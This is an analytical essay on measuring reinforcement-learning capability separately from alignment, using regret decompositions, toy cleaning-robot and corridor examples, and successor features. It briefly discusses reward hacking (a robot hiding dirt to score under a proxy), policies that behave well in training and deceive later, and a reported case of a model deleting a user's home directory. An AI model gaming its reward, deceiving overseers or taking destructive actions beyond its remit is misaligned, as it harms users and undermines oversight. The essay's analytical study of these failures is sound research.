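# Measuring capability separately from alignment in systems that turn reward functions into policies

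## Rewards, policies and the two questions to keep apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward, for its behaviour. When such a system behaves badly, it may lack capability, meaning that it is poor at earning the reward its designers chose. Or it may earn that reward very well, but the designers chose the wrong one. This is a failure of alignment, the fit between what a system does and what people want from it. A better optimiser fixes a lack of capability, but it can make a faulty reward more harmful because it finds more of the unwanted behaviours that score well.

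A bad result alone rarely shows which explanation is correct. It is easier to tell when a system takes in a reward function and produces a policy, which is a rule for behaving. An experimenter can then choose the reward function, look at the resulting policy, and examine the system and the reward function separately.

### From reward function to policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a notation that suits this purpose. They start with an environment, which consists of a set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function T that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. For a driver crossing a city, the states are the junctions, the actions are the turns available at each one, and T specifies where each turn leads.

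A reward function R attaches a number to each pair of state and action, between −1 and 1 in their paper. For a driver in a hurry, every turn costs an amount in proportion to the minutes that the next stretch of road takes. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no preference between routes, so the driver can go on counting in minutes.)

A policy π specifies an action for every state. Driving directions such as "left at the church, straight on at the bridge" are part of a policy. A complete policy also covers the junctions that the driver reaches only after a wrong turn.

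The return J of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from the start:

J_R(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), a 34-minute drive has a return of −34.

Regret is the return that a policy loses against the best one available:

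Reg(π, R) = max_π′ J_R(π′) − J_R(π)

If the quickest route takes 30 minutes, the 34-minute drive has a regret of 4. Regret is always measured against a stated reward function, so the same drive may have no regret under one that mainly penalises tolls.

The last piece is the planner, p, a function from reward functions to policies: p(R) = π. A satellite navigation app is an everyday example. The driver selects "fastest", "shortest" or "avoid tolls", and the app returns a route. Armstrong and Mindermann introduced the planner to describe human beings, and it includes all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner can therefore plan badly. Their greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which for the driver means the quickest next street, even if it is a dead end. Another of their planners produces the same policy for every reward function.

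### Two questions

The capability question is how good p(R) is under R. Regret measures this, regardless of what anyone wants. An experimenter can choose a reward function that no driver would want, such as the number of roundabouts on a route, and an app that finds the route with the most roundabouts has performed perfectly.

The alignment question is how close the given reward R̂, which the system receives, is to the true reward R*, which would express what the people concerned want. Suppose the driver has a carsick child in the back and selects "fastest". R̂ depends only on travel time, while R* also includes a large penalty for bends. The gap between them is the same however well the app plans routes, because the comparison doesn't involve the planner.

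A system that does well on one question can therefore do badly on the other. Van Roy (2025) illustrates this in *Reward Learning* with King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. The genie has zero regret under the reward Midas gave, even though his food and daughter turn to gold too. Separating the two questions requires knowing which reward the system was given, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not determine the planner and the reward.

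Defining R* also requires answering a question that mathematics cannot settle. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, ask whose wants should count (one person's, a company's, humanity's) and which kind: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that choices reveal, the preferences people would have if better informed, their wellbeing, or the values of a society. They also relay the philosopher Iason Gabriel's doubt that engineers can work on the technical problem and leave this question to others, since the possible targets differ in how costly and reliable the relevant data are. In a small test environment, the experimenter writes R* down. Outside one, any figure for the alignment question depends on someone's decision about whose wants count and which kind.

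### Rival ways of drawing the line

Researchers have divided the problem in different ways, and the meaning of "alignment" has varied with the division. Kenton and colleagues use "behaviour alignment" for the whole problem of creating an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants. They then describe two ways of dividing it, which they trace to Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah.

Under the define-optimise division, designers first define an objective that captures what people want, then seek behaviour that is optimal under it. This division is the closest to the two questions above. Defining the objective is the weak point, because nobody knows exactly what it should be and optimising the wrong one can cause harm. Designers can learn the objective from human feedback instead of writing it by hand, but Kenton and colleagues still expect errors, and a system that optimises a faulty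 objective does whatever that objective rewards.

The intent-competence division splits the problem into first building an agent that tries to do what a person wants, and then making it good at doing so. Christiano uses "alignment" only for the trying, not for correctly knowing what the person wants or for carrying it out. This approach is attractive because such an agent does harm only by mistake, which ought to rule out the most damaging behaviour. However, Kenton and colleagues concede that no one can yet define mathematically what it means for a machine to try to do something. Asking the system does not solve this, because its answer may not be trustworthy.

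A third division, between outer and inner alignment, comes from thinking about training. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a policy trained on that reward function tries to act on those preferences. Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers three main framings of the distinction, plus an intermediate one.

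- The behavioural framing puts a trained policy into a new environment and sorts what happens. The policy may be incompetent, or competent and desirable. If it is competent and undesirable, the failure is outer when the original reward function scores the behaviour highly and inner when it does not. A refinement looks at causes instead, and asks whether the training rewards or the learner's own tendencies in generalising did more to produce the misbehaviour.
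- The cognitive framing looks inside the network for goals, meaning internal representations of outcomes that track how highly the policy values them. A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.
- The online framing covers systems that go on learning in use. Here a failure is outer if better feedback could have changed the policy's goals quickly enough to prevent the harm.

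The behavioural framing treats incompetence as a separate category, so outer and inner alignment are both parts of alignment, and capability lies outside them. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* makes this explicit. In his scheme, outer and inner alignment together give intent alignment, but the agent's actions are safe only if it also has "capability robustness", meaning that it performs well on its own objective in unfamiliar conditions. One reviewer of that post asked for a toy model with real mathematics and raised the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's intentions are fine, but it is not obvious which capability is missing. "Competent" is also hard to define in Ngo's framing. A commenter on his essay noticed that it cannot mean earning high reward, because inner failures would then be impossible, and that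 it cannot mean desirable either.

davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, drops the term. He divides the problem into reward specification, which is finding a score J(π) whose near-best policies are desirable, and adequate policy learning, which is finding a policy whose score is within some small ε of the best. A policy that skilfully pursues the wrong thing and a policy that is merely clumsy now fail in the same way, by scoring too low. davidad thinks this is right because he sees no clean definition of incompetence that excludes policies which still kill everyone. His illustration is a system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere by oversight and is sorry afterwards.

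davidad's J scores everything a policy would do, including in rare situations that never come up in training. Erik Jenner objected in the comments that reward specification would then seem to have to catch policies that behave well in training and badly later, which is most of what people mean by inner alignment. davidad replied that J doesn't have to detect deception specifically, because a bad policy must do something bad somewhere and that lowers its score. Computing J, he said, is part of policy learning. He allowed that describing the environment realistically remains a hard part of specification. Jenner thought this brought the problem back, because a policy that can detect some difference between the description and the real world can score well under the description and do damage in deployment. He considered a description good enough to prevent this hopelessly intractable. davidad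 accepted that the weakness exists but guessed, without a proof, that the danger is proportional to the error in the model.

Jenner seems to have the stronger argument about a plan for making powerful systems safe, since the whole plan depends on a model of the world that nobody has. The objection is much weaker against measurement in small environments, where the experimenter's description fully defines the environment.

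*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* objects more radically that a training signal need not express what anyone wants. It argues that the signal shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, without having to resemble the result. This is a fair point about rewards used in training, where a poor match between R̂ and R* could still, with luck or skill, produce a good policy. The objection is weaker when the reward function is a request to a finished system, like the setting on the navigation app, because the system's job is then to act on what it receives.

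### A misread request

The choice between these divisions matters when a system misunderstands somebody. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose the assistant was trying to help and took "clean up" to mean "empty".

| Division | One half | Other half | Where the deleted files fall |
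|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and competence | Trying to do what the person wants | Succeeding | Competence |
| Define and optimise | An objective that captures what the person wants | Behaviour that is optimal for it | Definition, if the assistant's reading of the request counts as the objective |
| Outer and inner alignment | A training reward that captures preferences | A policy that goes on pursuing them | Outer if the training reward would have paid for the deletion, inner if not |
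| Reward specification and policy learning | A score whose best policies are desirable | A policy close to the best | Policy learning, provided the score penalises lost files |

Under Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned and deleting everything was a mistake. If we instead measure how well its reward matches the true reward, the assistant is misaligned despite its good intentions. The reward it worked from is highest for an empty desktop, while the true reward is highest for a tidy desktop with the files intact, so "delete everything" ranks at the top under the first and at the bottom under the second.

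Developers disagree on the same point. OpenAI classifies the desktop case under "misaligned goals" and has a separate category for execution errors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) restricts misalignment to harm that a system causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. Harm that it causes without realising is a "mistake", as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. ("Knowingly" here includes cases where training has taught a model to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.) By that standard the assistant made a mistake. The label matters in practice because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper's scope, arguing that ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary and that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely. davidad's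 oxygen example is meant to challenge this kind of reassurance.

Usage can vary even within one company. In July 2026 some users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lost files while the model was working on their computers without the usual restrictions. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as explaining that the model tried to redefine the variable pointing to the user's home directory and, through "an honest mistake", deleted the directory. This was more a slip in execution than a misreading, and calling it "honest" excuses it by reference to motive. OpenAI's system card for the same model treats going beyond the user's intent in coding tasks as misaligned behaviour. According to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, the card defines one grade of such behaviour as what a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly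 object to, and lists deleting cloud data without approval as an example. That definition does not depend on motive. To compare misalignment rates from two developers, a reader needs to know which kind of definition each has used.

In the measurements on reward functions below, alignment means reward match. R̂ and R* are both explicit in a test environment, so anyone can compute how differently they rank policies without a theory of what the system is trying to do. The result also stays the same when the planner changes, which is not guaranteed for any measure based on behaviour. One drawback is that an honest misreading counts as misalignment. Another is that a system that receives R̂ but skilfully pursues some other reward will usually show high regret under R̂ and look merely incapable. Intent alignment becomes hard to avoid with language models, which receive instructions in words and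 have to work out what the person meant.

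## Splitting a poor result into a capability part and an alignment part

Suppose a cleaning robot leaves a room dirty. Its planner may be weak, its reward function may be wrong, or both. To estimate how much each contributes, we can start with regret under the true reward R*, which measures the total loss, and split it algebraically into two parts. The parts always add up to the total, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

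### Two ways to divide the same regret

Write π* for the best policy under the true reward R*, and π̂ for the best policy under the given reward R̂. The system receives R̂ and produces p(R̂), so its total regret is J*(π*) − J*(p(R̂)). Adding and subtracting J*(π̂), the true return of a perfect planner that works from the given reward, leaves the total unchanged:

J*(π*) − J*(p(R̂)) = [J*(π*) − J*(π̂)] + [J*(π̂) − J*(p(R̂))]

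The left bracket is what people lose when a flawless planner optimises R̂ instead of R*. The actual planner doesn't appear in it, so it looks like an alignment part. The right bracket compares the flawless planner with the actual one when both are given R̂, so it looks like a capability part.

Nothing forces the calculation to go through π̂, though. It can go through p(R*) instead, the policy that the actual planner would produce if it received the true reward:

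J*(π*) − J*(p(R̂)) = [J*(π*) − J*(p(R*))] + [J*(p(R*)) − J*(p(R̂))]

The capability part, on the left, compares a flawless planner with the actual one when both work from R*. The alignment part, on the right, is the change in true return when the actual planner receives R̂ instead of R*.

Both calculations start from the ideal system (exact planner, true reward) and end at the real system. The "reward-first" order replaces the reward and then the planner, and the "planner-first" order does the reverse.

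A robot with one state and three actions is enough to show the difference. It acts once, so its return is the reward for that action.

| Action | True reward R* | Given reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 8 |
| Hide the dirt | 0 | 10 |
| Idle | 2 | 0 |

These numbers could arise if the designer rewarded a floor that looks clean and deducted two points for the time that cleaning takes. The owner would rather have visible dirt than dirt under the rug, so she values idling slightly more than hiding the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so might close its eyes.

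Three planners receive R̂. The exact planner takes the action with the highest reward, which is Hide under R̂. Another always takes the second-best action, which is Clean. The third idles whatever reward it receives.

| Planner | Action under R̂ | Total regret | Reward-first (alignment + capability) | Planner-first (capability + alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Hide | 10 | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 |
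| Second-best | Clean | 0 | 10 − 10 | 8 − 8 |
| Always idle | Idle | 8 | 10 − 2 | 8 + 0 |

In the planner-first entry for the second-best planner, the second-best action under R* is Idle, with a true return of 2, so the capability part is 10 − 2 = 8. Replacing R* with R̂ moves the robot from Idle to Clean, so the alignment part is 2 − 10 = −8.

### Parts below zero

The second-best planner has no regret. It does best of the three because the top action under the incorrect reward R̂ is a bad one, and this planner never picks it. Its capability part in the reward-first order is −10, which would mean that its weakness as a planner saved the owner ten points.

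Ties aside, the reward-first capability part can be negative only if R̂ is hackable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a given reward R̂ hackable when R̂ and R* rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the capability part is negative, the actual policy has a higher true return than π̂. It can't also have a higher return under R̂, because π̂ is the best policy under that reward, so the two rewards rank this pair in opposite orders. Clean and Hide are such a pair. In the planner-first order, the alignment part can be negative only if the planner does better on the true reward when it receives the wrong one, which an exact planner never does.

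Negative parts also turn up with a more ordinary planner than one that takes the second-best action. Much research on human choices assumes what Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For the robot, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(k·R̂(a)), where k sets how sharply it favours high rewards. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a general version of this set-up, with the agent's value function and optimising power k as separate parameters. As k grows, the agent's behaviour concentrates on the outcomes it values most.

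With the robot's rewards, the formula gives these returns:

| k | Return under R̂ | Return under R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Exact planner | 10 | 0 |

Each step down the table is a better planner by the reward it received. The true return edges up and then falls to nothing. Every planner in the table except the exact one has a negative capability part in the reward-first order, since π̂ has a true return of 0 and each of them collects more than that. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about proxies, the stand-in objectives that a system learns from: the more capable the system, the more it matters how good its proxy is. (Experiments on larger systems have found a similar rise and fall, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes.)

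Statistical learning theory has a decomposition that looks safer. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use it to argue that trained models almost never satisfy the objective they were trained on. They take the gap between a trained model's loss (its error, on the whole population of cases it will meet) and the lowest loss any function could achieve, and write it as a sum of three errors:

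- Approximation error arises because the network can't represent the best function.
- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of data.
- Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to that sample.

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as non-negative. This is correct for approximation and estimation error, because each compares a model with the best one in a set that contains it. But the optimisation error can be negative. It compares the trained model with the one that best fits the sample, but scores both on the population, and a model that fits the sample less closely can do better on new cases. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. The robot's case has the same structure, with R̂ in place of the sample and R* in place of the population. In general, a term can be negative whenever it compares a policy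 with the optimum of a proxy but scores both by the true objective.

Maier and colleagues exclude misspecification, the gap between the formal objective and what the developer intended, from this sum. It is a second kind of error that would remain even if training were perfect. Their approach is close to the one needed here, which uses a separate standard for each question.

### The two orders assign blame differently

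For the second-best planner, the split depends on the order, even though the robot, rewards and outcome are the same. The reward-first order attributes a 10-point loss to the reward and a 10-point gain to the planner, while the planner-first order attributes an 8-point loss to the planner and an 8-point gain to the reward.

The idle robot, a more ordinary case, idles under any reward, so giving it R* would change nothing and the planner-first alignment part is 0. The reward-first order still attributes 10 to the reward, because that bracket measures the effect R̂ would have on an exact planner.

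Subtracting one alignment part from the other shows how far the orders disagree:

[J*(π*) − J*(π̂)] − [J*(p(R*)) − J*(p(R̂))]

This is 0 for the exact planner, 18 for the second-best planner and 10 for the idle one. Statisticians call such a quantity an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, the harm from a wrong reward depends on the planner. The interaction is always zero when the planner is exact or when R̂ equals R*. So the two orders always agree when only the planner or only the reward is wrong, and the whole loss then belongs to that one part.

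Economists face the same difficulty when they divide a change in inequality, for example, among its causes. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) points out that when inputs combine non-linearly, their contributions often depend on the order in which the analyst sets them to zero. The paper recommends a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over the possible orders. Two inputs have two possible orders, so each contribution is the average of two numbers. The exact robot gets 10 for alignment and 0 for capability, the second-best robot gets 1 and −1, and the idle robot gets 5 and 3.

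These averages no longer depend on the order, but it is unclear how an owner would use them. The 1 and −1 look like two trivial effects, when two large ones cancel. The averages also attribute 5 points of regret to the idle robot's reward, even though that reward has no influence on the robot.

Each order contains one number with a practical meaning, the bracket on the right. The planner-first alignment part is the owner's gain from correcting the reward and keeping the planner. The reward-first capability part is her gain from installing an exact planner and keeping the reward. For the idle robot these gains are 0 and −2, but making both changes gains 8. For the second-best robot they are −8 and −10, so either change alone would make the result worse.

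### Scoring capability under the given reward

An evaluator who judged planners by the true outcome would rank the second-best robot at the top with 10, then the idle one with 2, and the exact one last with 0, even though the exact one is the only planner that always finds the best action.

The capability score avoids this because it never uses R*. It takes the return of p(R̂) under R̂ and scales it so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Under R̂ the worst action earns 0 and the best earns 10, which gives:

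- exact planner: 10/10 = 1.0
- second-best planner: 8/10 = 0.8
- always idle: 0/10 = 0

Two evaluators who disagree completely about what the owner wants will still agree on these scores. They can then argue about R* separately.

A general claim about a planner's capability needs scores on many reward functions, however, because the score depends on which one the planner receives. The second-best planner scores 0.8 because Clean comes close behind Hide under R̂. If it received R* and the evaluator scored it under R*, it would choose Idle and score 0.2. The idle planner would also score 0.2 under R*, but it would score 1.0 under any reward function that ranked Idle highest.

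The reward-first alignment part, J*(π*) − J*(π̂), doesn't involve the actual planner, but it is a crude measure of alignment because it depends only on the top policy under R̂. If the designer raised the given reward for Clean from 8 to 10.1, this part would drop from 10 to 0, even though the given reward for Hide would still be almost as high and a slightly imperfect planner could easily choose Hide. A distance between the two reward functions can also account for the other policies.

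### The table of true returns

When an experimenter can choose the reward the system receives, it is safest to report the four true returns used to calculate both splits. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down R* and R̂ for the test environment before running the system.
2. Find the best policy under each of them, either by listing every policy or with an exact planning algorithm.
3. Run the actual planner once with R* and once with R̂, and change nothing else.
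4. Score all four policies under R* and enter the results in a two-by-two table.
5. Score p(R̂) under R̂ as well, to get the capability score.

In the table below, the top row and either of the other rows make up one such two-by-two table. (With the exact planner as the system under test, both rows would be the same.)

| Planner | True return when given R* | True return when given R̂ |
|---|---|---|
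| Exact | 10 | 0 |
| Actual: second-best | 2 | 10 |
| Actual: always idle | 2 | 2 |

Starting from the top left, the reward-first order moves right and then down, while the planner-first order moves down and then right. With all four numbers, a reader can work out either split, the interaction and the effect of each repair, but can't recover the rest from a capability part of −10 alone.

If several policies tie for best under R̂ but have different true returns, the top right cell is ambiguous. For example, if Idle had also earned 10 under R̂, an exact planner could have chosen either Hide or Idle, and the entry should be "0 to 2".

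Step 3 makes the table more informative than watching the robot at work. A robot that cleans might be an exact planner with the true reward or a second-best planner with the wrong one. This is a small example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved, that behaviour alone doesn't determine the planner and reward. Changing the reward distinguishes the two robots, because the exact planner switches from Clean to Hide when it receives R̂, and the second-best planner switches from Clean to Idle when it receives R*.

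Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used a similar table to study a different question, whether a designer should give a limited agent the designer's own goals. The rows show the choice of reward (the designer's own, or whichever one serves the designer best), and the columns show the limits on the agent.

In their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. In one experiment, the bird can't see the worm until it reaches the same square, and it keeps no record of where it has already looked. Given the designer's reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird that moved at random, which ate 0.0060. The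 researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that puts most of its weight on actions the bird hasn't taken recently and only a little on food. With this reward, the same bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. A reference agent without the bird's limits, which tracked where the worm might still be, ate 0.1153.

These figures fill three of the four cells if we treat the reference agent as an exact planner with the true reward. The total regret of the novelty-seeking bird is 0.1153 − 0.0745 = 0.0408. In the planner-first order, the capability part is about 0.1153 and the alignment part is about −0.0745. The alignment part is negative, as it was for the cleaning robot, and here it comes from a reward that the designers chose on purpose. The reward-first split also needs the return of an unlimited agent that pursues the novelty reward, which is not among the reported results.

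Another experiment let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. At depth zero, it moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At depth eight, the furthest it ever needed to look, the designer's reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the altered reward helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues expect this pattern elsewhere, with moderately limited agents benefiting most.

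In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh later developed a method that improves the agent's reward while the agent is running. An evaluator who finds a large gap between R̂ and R* should ask whether the designer added it to compensate for a weak planner. If so, the reward may need to change when the planner improves, because a reward that helps an agent with limited memory might well distract one that remembers everything.

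### A ratio instead of a sum

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, proposed in 2020 to make capability and alignment multiply. His post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* deals with the procedure that trains most neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges each of a network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The designer sets the loss L, which he calls the base objective. The training procedure may in effect be pursuing some other quantity G. (Harris calls G the "true objective", which is confusing here, because it corresponds to the reward pursued and not to the true reward.)

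Capability is the long-run average improvement on an objective since the start of training:

C(L) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × Σ [L(t) − L(0)], summed over steps t = 1 to T

Lower loss is better, so a capable optimiser has a negative C. A commenter asked Harris why he didn't simply use the final improvement divided by T. Harris answered that this would shrink to zero for any optimiser whose loss settles at a fixed value.

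The alignment factor α is the improvement on the base objective divided by the improvement on the objective pursued:

α = C(L) / C(G), and therefore C(L) = α × C(G)

Harris explains this with delegation. When a person delegates a goal to a subordinate, the person's success equals how good the subordinate is at pursuing his own goals, multiplied by how much those goals also serve the person's goal.

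Harris compares three training runs. Run A reaches the lowest possible loss. Run B starts from different parameters and gets stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss. Both end where every slope is zero, which is where he took G to be fully minimised, so they are equally capable and A is better aligned. Run C heads for the same lowest point as A but takes steps of a fixed size, so it keeps moving around that point without settling there, which makes it less capable. Oddly, the definitions also count the gain from a larger network as better alignment instead of greater capability. Adding neurons lets training reach a lower loss, but training brings the slopes to zero equally well in a small network.

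The scheme is attractive because it measures capability on the objective the system pursues, much as the capability score uses R̂. It also tests generalisation by changing only the objective and checking whether the optimiser's capability stays about the same.

Commenters found two faults, and Harris conceded both. One is in his definition of G as the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss. He chose this sum because gradient descent stops when all the slopes reach zero. But the slopes are also zero at a hilltop. If training starts just beside one, gradient descent moves away onto steeper ground, so the sum rises. A procedure that minimised the sum would move towards the hilltop. One commenter suggested looking for stable resting points instead, and Harris later wrote that the objective in his post had the wrong form and that he was working on a correction. The verdicts on runs A, B and C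 and the claim about neurons all depend on G, so they lose their support.

The other fault is that α depends on the units of measurement. Suppose L falls by 8 on average and G by 4, so that α is 2. If someone measures G in units a tenth of the size, it falls by 40 and α becomes 0.2, even though the training is the same. (Adding a constant to G doesn't change α, because the subtraction removes it.) Harris agreed that alignment factors are therefore not uniquely defined and that this could make his definitions less useful. Scaling both objectives from worst to best would fix the units, but this requires knowing the worst and best values.

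The cleaning robot illustrates another problem that scaling doesn't fix. With Idle as the starting point and R̂ as the objective pursued, the exact planner gains 10 under R̂ and loses 2 under R*, so its α is −0.2. The second-best planner gains 8 under both, so its α is 1. The idle planner gains nothing under either, so its α is 0/0. The reward functions are the same in all three cases, but α changes because it depends on where the planner ends up as well as on how well the rewards agree. It can therefore describe how a whole system performed, but it can't measure reward match independently of the planner.

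Harris also pointed out in the post that a long-run average ignores temporary harm, so a system could do something terrible, reverse it later and still count as well aligned. Discounted return handles this better because it includes every step and gives the early ones the most weight. He later said that he disagreed with around 20% of the post but still thought it a decent first stab at the definitions.

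*SAHOO* (2026) studies systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles. It defines a "Capability Alignment Ratio" as the gain in quality since the start divided by the accumulated drift away from alignment. This ratio doesn't measure how aligned a system is. A gain of 10 with a drift of 5 gives the same ratio as a gain of 2 with a drift of 1, though the first system has drifted five times as far. The ratio is undefined for a system that improves without drifting, because the formula divides by zero.

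## How a system turns a reward function into a policy: worked examples

To fill in the table of true returns, an experimenter has to give the same planner two reward functions and compare the resulting policies. Only some systems allow this. They include, from simplest to most general, exact planners, noisily rational planners, successor features and forward-backward representations. The last two do most of their computation before they are given a reward function.

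An agent starts in a room with two doors. Going Left leads to room A, where the run ends. Going Right leads to room B, and the next step takes the agent to room C, where the run ends. The agent collects a room's reward on entering it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going Left returns r(A), and going Right returns r(B) + 0.9 × r(C), because the agent reaches C one step after B.

### Exact planning in a known environment

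An exact planner has a model of where every action leads. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes the planner's two operations. Policy evaluation calculates the action value Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Policy improvement then switches to the action with the highest Q in every state, which never makes the policy worse. Under certain conditions, repeating the two operations leads to the best policy.

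Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth nothing and C is worth 1.2, and the agent starts with the policy "go Left". Evaluation gives Left a value of 1 and Right a value of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the planner switches to Right. A second round changes nothing, so Right is the best policy. If C is worth only 1.05, Right has a value of 0.945 and the agent stays with Left.

This planner has zero regret under every reward function, so an evaluator can use it to find the best possible return, or the worst by multiplying all the rewards by −1. However, it needs a complete description of the environment and has to plan again for every new reward function.

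### A noisily rational planner

The noisily rational planner from the cleaning-robot example also works here, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(k × Q). *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) uses a version that multiplies a reference policy's probability for each action by exp(Q/T), where the temperature T equals 1/k, so the agent stays close to the reference policy when T is high.

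When C is worth 1.2, Left has a value of 1 and Right has a value of 1.08. The planner goes Right with probability 0.52 when k is 1, 0.69 when k is 10 and 0.9997 when k is 100. Because there are only two actions, these probabilities are also the planner's capability scores.

Unlike the exact planner's policy, this planner's policy depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the preferences unchanged, but at k = 10 it raises the probability of going Right from 0.69 to 0.9997. An evaluator who compares noisy planners must therefore fix the scale first. In environments with several choices in a row, the definition must also specify whether Q assumes that later choices are perfect or noisy.

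### Successor features

Planning from scratch for each reward function repeats a lot of work, since Right leads through B to C whatever the rooms are worth. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the system learns about the environment without a task reward, so that it can later produce a policy for a new reward function with no further training or planning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that a designer could in principle list every reward function to some precision and find the best policy for each. But with rewards from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, three rooms already give 1,331 reward functions, so a practical method has to use what the tasks have in common.

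Barreto and colleagues do this by separating where a policy goes from what the places are worth. The designer chooses d features, φ, which are numbers that describe each step. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

The weights w define the task. For example, a producer's production line stays the same while prices change. The features are the goods, and the weights are their prices.

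The successor features ψ of an action are the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect to meet after taking it:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(first step) + γφ(second step) + γ²φ(third step) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of its successor features: Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Suppose the designer of the corridor system chooses two features, one for room A and one for room C. Going left enters A on the first step, so its successor features are (1, 0). Going right enters C on the second step, so its successor features are (0, 0.9). The system can now evaluate left and right under any pair of rewards for A and C.

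| Rewards for A and C | Value of Left | Value of Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.05 | 1 | 0.945 | Left |
| 1 and 1.2 | 1 | 1.08 | Right |

These are the exact planner's answers, but the system didn't have to look at the environment again.

The corridor is unusually simple because the agent makes only one choice. In general, ψ depends on what the agent does later, so the system needs successor features for many policies. Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies and use a method they call generalised policy improvement. For a new w, the system calculates the value of each action under every policy in the library and takes the action with the highest value. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, and it can be better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different states. If the values are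 wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy can be worse than the best policy in the library by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained a single network to cover a whole family of policies. It takes a vector z as an extra input, and the policy π_z picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. Touati and colleagues describe how to train such a system:

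1. Choose the features φ and collect transitions from the environment, with no rewards attached.
2. Draw a random z and a transition from state s, by action a, to state s′.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between ψ(s, a, z) and φ(s′) + γψ(s′, π_z(s′), z).
4. Repeat with many transitions and many values of z.

Step 3 makes the predictions consistent. What the agent expects to meet from now on should equal what it meets at the next step plus the discounted expectation from there. Touati and colleagues got better results when they trained only the product ψ · z, because the policy uses only that product.

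Given a reward function R, the system uses linear regression to find the weights z that bring φ · z, a weighted sum of the features φ, closest to R on average over the states in its data. It then follows the policy π_z. If training was perfect and R is exactly a weighted sum of the features, this policy is optimal for R.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) uses one vector for the policy and another for the reward. An evaluator can do the same to estimate the true return of a policy that the system produced for a different reward. Suppose the given rewards for A and C are 1 and 1.2, but the true ones are 1 and 1.05. The system goes Right, whose successor features are (0, 0.9), so the true return is 0.945 and the regret under the true reward is 0.055. This estimate is only as good as the learned ψ, so running the policy to measure its return is more reliable when possible.

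### A correct reward that the system cannot represent

Suppose the owner wants the agent to visit B as well. She sets the rewards at 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. Going Right is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22, and going Left is still worth 1.

The system's features mark only A and C, so the regression recovers their weights, 1 and 0.8, but can't represent the reward for B. The system therefore calculates a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Right and goes Left. The owner loses 0.22 as a result, even though she stated her reward correctly.

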